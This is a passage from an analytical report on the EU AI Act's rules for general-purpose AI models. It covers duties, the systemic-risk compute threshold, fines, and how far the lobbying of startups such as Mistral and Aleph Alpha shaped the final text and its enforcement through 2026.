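The second duty addresses much of the complaint about upstream faults. A startup with a recruitment tool no longer depends on the provider's goodwill for basic information, though the duty does not require the provider to repair a model. The public gets much less information. Bommasani and colleagues counted 25 requirements for general-purpose models in the Act, and only one, the training summary, requires providers to tell the public anything.

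Providers of open-source models do not have to meet the first two duties or appoint a representative. To qualify, they must use a free and open licence and publish the model's parameters, architecture and information on its use. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary, and the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* argued that the tiers already gave open-source developers enough room, because well-run projects document their work anyway. The exemption therefore mostly helps projects with poor documentation, and leaves the firms that build on their models without adequate information.

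### Models with systemic risk

The Act calls a risk systemic if it comes from a model's high-impact capabilities, has a significant effect on the EU market and could spread widely through the products built on the model. High-impact capabilities are ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Genna calls this close to a tautology, and it leaves the Commission wide discretion.

Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, which is one of two ways it can enter the upper tier. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides whether to accept that argument.

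The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. This power matters because compute is a poor guide to smaller models, as the previous section explained. Annex XIII gives the criteria for designation, which include the number of parameters, the data, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the number of users. It keeps the figure of 10,000 business users as a sign of high market impact. The Commission can also change the threshold as technology develops.

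Article 55 also requires providers in this tier to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. The December draft had required an energy report as well, but energy use became part of the technical documentation instead.

Few companies were in this tier at first. In August 2024, Bommasani and colleagues used outside estimates to list eight models from seven developers. They also criticised the Act for not giving independent researchers access to these models. Carey (2025) objects more broadly in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act assesses systemic risk in the model, although the harm may appear only in a system built with it. That system may escape close oversight if its use is not on the high-risk list. The three governments' argument about uses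 therefore had some merit, but it supports better rules for systems rather than weaker ones for models.

Mensch eventually softened his criticism. In March 2025 he still thought the Act might have been premature and too focused on technology, but he said it was "in a workable state", according to Bertuzzi (2025).

### Codes of practice and fines

Article 56 keeps part of what France, Germany and Italy had asked for. The AI Office invites providers to help write codes of practice, with support from researchers, civil society and others. A provider can rely on a code to show compliance until the EU has harmonised technical standards. A provider that does not sign must show compliance in another way. The Commission can write common rules itself if a code is late or inadequate. The first code appeared in July 2025, about two months after the deadline.

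The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, compared with 2% or €10 million in the Parliament's version. The Commission could not impose these fines until 2 August 2026. This one-year delay is the closest the Act comes to the sanction-free period in the non-paper.

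A downstream firm such as super.ai can also complain to the AI Office if it believes that a provider such as OpenAI has broken the rules. The Act does not settle who would pay for any resulting harm.

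## Did startup concerns shape the final rules?

Startups got part of what they wanted from the AI Act, but other organisations had often asked for the same things. The table compares the main 2023 positions with the law. The column for the German association, KI Bundesverband, combines its July and November papers.

| | Parliament | European AI Forum | German association | France, Germany and Italy | Final Act |
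|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic duties | Seven, from risk reduction to registration | Documentation, internal red-teaming, cooperation with the authority | A short list of minimum duties | A public model card | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary |
| Heavier duties | Generative models | Closed models | None | None | Models with systemic risk |
| Compute threshold | None | Opposed | Opposed | None | 10^25 FLOP |
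| Open models | Same duties | No further duties | Protection from liability for authors of free components | Same model card | Exempt from most duties below the upper tier |
| Information for downstream firms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only the model card | Yes, except from exempt open models |
| Outside checks | Independent experts help to assess risks | Vetted testers and regular audits for closed models | Standard tests under a certification authority | A body that could check model cards | The Commission can demand information and evaluate models |
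| Maximum fine | 2% of turnover or €10 million | Not specified | Not specified | None at first | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

Suppose a European startup trains a language model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, which takes about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The startup can publish the model and its documentation, or keep the model closed and sell access.

- The Parliament's text would have given the startup all seven general duties and the three for generative models in either case.
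- Under the Forum's scheme, the open model would have needed only documentation, internal red-teaming and cooperation with the authority. The closed model would also have needed a system for reducing risks, outside testers before release, audits afterwards and documentation for downstream firms.
- The German association would have given both versions a short list of duties, but it never settled the list.
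- The three governments would have required a model card for both, with no fines at first.
- The final Act requires technical documentation, information for downstream firms, a copyright policy and a training summary for the closed model. The open one needs only the policy and the summary.

If the startup trained the same model on 25 trillion tokens, the result would be:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (25 × 10^12) = 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP

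The Act would then presume that the model had high-impact capabilities. In the upper tier, the open version would lose its exemption, and both versions would need risk assessments, adversarial testing, incident reports and stronger security. Under the Forum's scheme, the obligations would not change, because they depended only on whether a model was open.

### What the Forum got

The law includes two things the Forum wanted, relief for open models and documentation for downstream firms. These conflict in practice because most open models are exempt from the duty to inform downstream firms, so a startup that uses one may receive less information than the Forum intended.

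The Forum lost on the compute threshold and the separate tier for systemic risk. Its plan was stricter than the Act in one respect, because it would have required outside testing and regular audits for every closed model, however small. The Act has no routine audits of this kind.

On 10 December 2023, two days after the deal, Jeannette Gorzala, a vice president of the European AI Forum, called the "incorporation of several recommendations of the EAIF" a gratifying achievement. The statement does not identify the recommendations, but it welcomes support for open source, tests of high-risk systems in real conditions, fines that take account of a company's size, and the exemption for research. Only the support for open source had been in the October scheme. The Forum thought that the rules for models largely followed the Spanish presidency's recent proposals, and its president, Daniel Abbou,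 was "still critical" of the separate tier.

The rules on fines were also less favourable to small model developers than to other small firms. The Act as adopted in 2024 caps most fines for small firms at the lower of two amounts, but it caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at the higher amount, whatever their size. A model startup with €5 million in turnover could in theory face a fine of €15 million, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

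Others had already proposed the parts of the law that match the Forum's wishes. The Parliament's June text required instructions for downstream firms, and Mozilla called for lighter duties on open-source developers in August. The Forum's support in October may have helped these ideas, but there is no sign that their adoption depended on it.

### The companies' access to ministers

Aleph Alpha and Mistral had much better access to governments than companies their size usually have. Much of the detailed evidence comes from Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels and LobbyControl in Germany, two groups that campaign against corporate influence on politics. Their meeting records are useful, but their conclusions warrant more caution.

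Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) counted 12 meetings between Aleph Alpha and German ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023. The company met Chancellor Olaf Scholz and the economy minister, Robert Habeck, among others. In August, its chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, also met the whole cabinet at its retreat in Meseberg. LobbyControl obtained papers in which Aleph Alpha argued that the law should regulate applications rather than models, a position the German government later took.

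Mistral had 22 employees and was about two months old when its representatives met Roberto Viola, who led the Commission's digital department. The French transparency authority had barred Mistral's co-founder Cédric O, the former minister, from lobbying his old colleagues in government. He and Arthur Mensch, the company's chief executive, sat on a government committee on generative AI, alongside members from Google and Meta.

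Mistral and another French startup, Dust, also had dinner with President Macron. Afterwards Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote that he had said something one week and seen the head of state make an announcement based on it the next. This remark, which campaigners often quote, is weak evidence about the Act because Polu wrote it in mid-June 2023, five months before the non-paper, and did not say which announcement he meant.

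Both chief executives were satisfied with the outcome. Mensch told Le Monde that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us", and Andrulis said a lot of work had led to significant improvements at the end. This suggests the companies gained something from the negotiations, though they could have been content with concessions that others won.

Wang (2025), in *通用人工智能监管决策研究*, an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, makes the most systematic case for the companies' influence. It uses process tracing, a method that reconstructs a decision step by step to find out what led to what. The thesis asks why the Parliament resisted American technology companies until June 2023, while the final deal gave way on several points after two small European companies became involved. It tests three explanations:

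- The startups had privileged channels to their own governments. Wang finds good support for this, because both companies began serious lobbying only after June and quickly reached the top of government.
- They used different arguments or tactics. Wang rejects this, because large and small companies alike warned that the Act would harm Europe's competitiveness, and both used private meetings as well as the press.
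- Governments found them more credible. Wang thinks this likely, since the startups stood for European technological independence, but concedes that the evidence is indirect.

The first explanation is less certain than it seems. Wang found few records of American companies lobbying national governments directly, but such records are incomplete. Documents that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained from the Swedish government, reported in *Byte by byte*, show that Google and Microsoft sent several position papers to member states during the trilogues. Meta sent them a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of provisions. The startups may have had warmer relations with the French and German governments, but those governments heard from other companies too.

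The timing does not show whether startup concerns shaped the rules either. The trilogues began in June, so governments had to respond to the Parliament's text that summer whether or not startups lobbied them. Wang also relies on the campaign groups for much of the evidence about access, and acknowledges that missing EU documents leave gaps in the causal chain.

Peer-reviewed work on this question is scarce. Wang's literature review describes a study by Francesca Palmiotto in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*, which traces how protection of fundamental rights changed from draft to draft. Another, by Jonas Tallberg and colleagues in *Business and Politics*, uses responses to a public consultation to compare what companies and other groups wanted. As Wang describes them, neither tests whether startups changed the rules for models.

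The companies' influence was also separate from the Forum's. Aleph Alpha signed the Forum's October statement, which accepted binding duties for every model, but told the German government that the law should not regulate models. The government adopted the second position. If Aleph Alpha persuaded it, the company succeeded at the expense of the scheme it had signed with the Forum.

### Other pressures on the governments

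By 13 October, according to Bitkom (2023), Germany's main digital industry association, France, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia and Ireland had written a non-paper that would remove foundation models from the Act, and a German government statement had the same aim. The three governments' position in November was therefore less sudden than Taylor Wessing suggested when it described a sudden U-turn under pressure from national AI companies. Aleph Alpha and Mistral had been lobbying since the summer, so they could still have influenced the German and French governments. But it is harder to explain the Danish, Estonian, Irish and Czech positions by a wish to protect these two companies.

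Large companies and trade associations were pushing in the same direction:

- Google opposed the use of compute and user numbers to sort models, as the Forum did. It wanted performance tests and a code of practice instead. But it also called universal outside red-teaming disproportionate, whereas the Forum wanted outside testers for every closed model.
- The French and German employers' federations, MEDEF and BDI, wrote to the negotiators in November to oppose the two-tier approach, as Table.Media reported.
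- In DIGITALEUROPE's *Let’s give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), 33 industry representatives supported limiting the rules for foundation models to transparency. They argued that nobody could measure whether a model was "high-impact".
- Four days later, DOT Europe and other IT associations criticised the scope and definitions of the planned rules.

In its letter, DIGITALEUROPE warned that bringing one AI product into compliance could cost a firm with 50 employees well over €300,000. That figure came from a study for the Commission and concerned AI products, so it is weak evidence of what documenting a foundation model would cost.

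Unlike Google, Microsoft wanted the Act to cover only the most capable foundation models, as it wrote in a paper of 13 October. The final law is fairly close to this because it puts the heaviest duties on those models, though it also puts lighter ones on the rest. Microsoft's position was closer to the final text than Mistral's or the Forum's, but that doesn't prove Microsoft influenced the law.

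The governments also had their own reasons for meeting the companies. In April 2023, before most of Aleph Alpha's meetings, an internal memo in the German economy ministry recommended making the ministry more visible in AI because the subject was getting so much press. A Commission briefing for a meeting with Mistral noted that 73% of foundation models came from the United States and 15% from China. Politicians who wanted a European competitor had reason to seek out Mistral and Aleph Alpha, so some of the meetings probably reflect what the governments already wanted.

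Mistral's role became more controversial when Microsoft announced a partnership with it in February 2024, after the governments had approved the Act's text. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft invested €15 million and would train and distribute Mistral's models on its servers. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the two companies had been planning the partnership during the negotiations. He also reported that large American companies had lobbied less towards the end because Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them. Green members of the Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft.

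The partnership weakened Mistral's claim to be an independent European alternative. But there is no public proof that the companies coordinated their lobbying, and Mistral had its own reasons to oppose the rules. The investment was also small compared with the €105 million that Mistral had raised within weeks of its founding.

The startups' main defeat was that the Act imposes several binding duties on models, when the three governments had asked for none beyond a model card. The negotiators also chose a lower compute threshold than the governments had wanted. They did make narrower changes after the non-paper, dropping the plan for outside testers vetted by the authorities, exempting most open models and giving codes of practice a larger role. Lobbying by startups probably contributed to these changes, and the exemption suited Mistral, which had published its first model openly. But Google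 also opposed the outside testers, and the Forum wanted them for closed models.

### How the rules have affected startups

Most European AI startups are not subject to the rules for model providers. In guidelines of July 2025, the Commission said a model would generally count as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it could generate language, or images or video from text. A firm that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third as much compute as the original training did. For a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, the threshold would be 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Fine-tuning usually takes far less, so most startups that adapt a model stay well below the threshold.

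The upper tier affects even fewer European companies. Mistral is the clearest case, since Mistral Large was probably above the threshold by 2024. That year, Aleph Alpha shifted its focus from competing on large general-purpose models to software for companies and public agencies.

According to Bertuzzi, Mensch still called the Act workable in March 2025. But in July, leaders of more than 40 companies, including Mensch and the heads of Airbus and ASML, asked the Commission to pause the rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models for two years. The Commission refused, and the duties for models began to apply in August as planned.

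By then Mistral, Aleph Alpha and smaller European developers such as Pleias in Paris had signed the code of practice, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Mistral evidently found the code acceptable, even though its chief executive had just asked for a delay.

The companies that wanted a pause later got one for high-risk systems. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk systems in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028. The delay probably matters to more startups than any change to the rules for models, since the appliedAI Institute for Europe had put about a quarter of German AI startups in the high-risk class.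 It also means that most of the duties behind the fears in the 2022 survey have not begun, so nobody can yet tell whether those fears were justified.

The European AI Forum had turned to other problems by then. In October 2025 it said the Commission's strategy for using AI in business and government lacked clear measures and coordination with other EU policies. Abbou welcomed the recognition that regulation alone would not give Europe digital sovereignty.

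The Commission's powers to enforce the rules for models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes, impose fines and have models taken off the market. Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers in the upper tier had to answer additional questions.

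The EU sent information requests to several dozen companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the recipients, so it is unclear how many were European startups. Any startups that did receive a request had to spend time on it, but no public figures show the cost.

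Startups that build on other companies' models, such as super.ai, can now use their right under the Act to complain about the providers of those models, because the Commission has opened a channel for complaints.

So far the Commission's public follow-up has concerned American companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how the companies had changed their risk assessments. The newsletter also covers an open letter in which The Future Society, two other organisations and several researchers urged EU leaders to enforce the rules fully. They argued that this would benefit European companies, and that the EU needed to verify providers' claims about their models because the most demanding duties relied on the providers' own declarations. Outside testers and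 auditors would have done some of that verification under the Forum's 2023 scheme, but small European developers of closed models would have faced the same checks.
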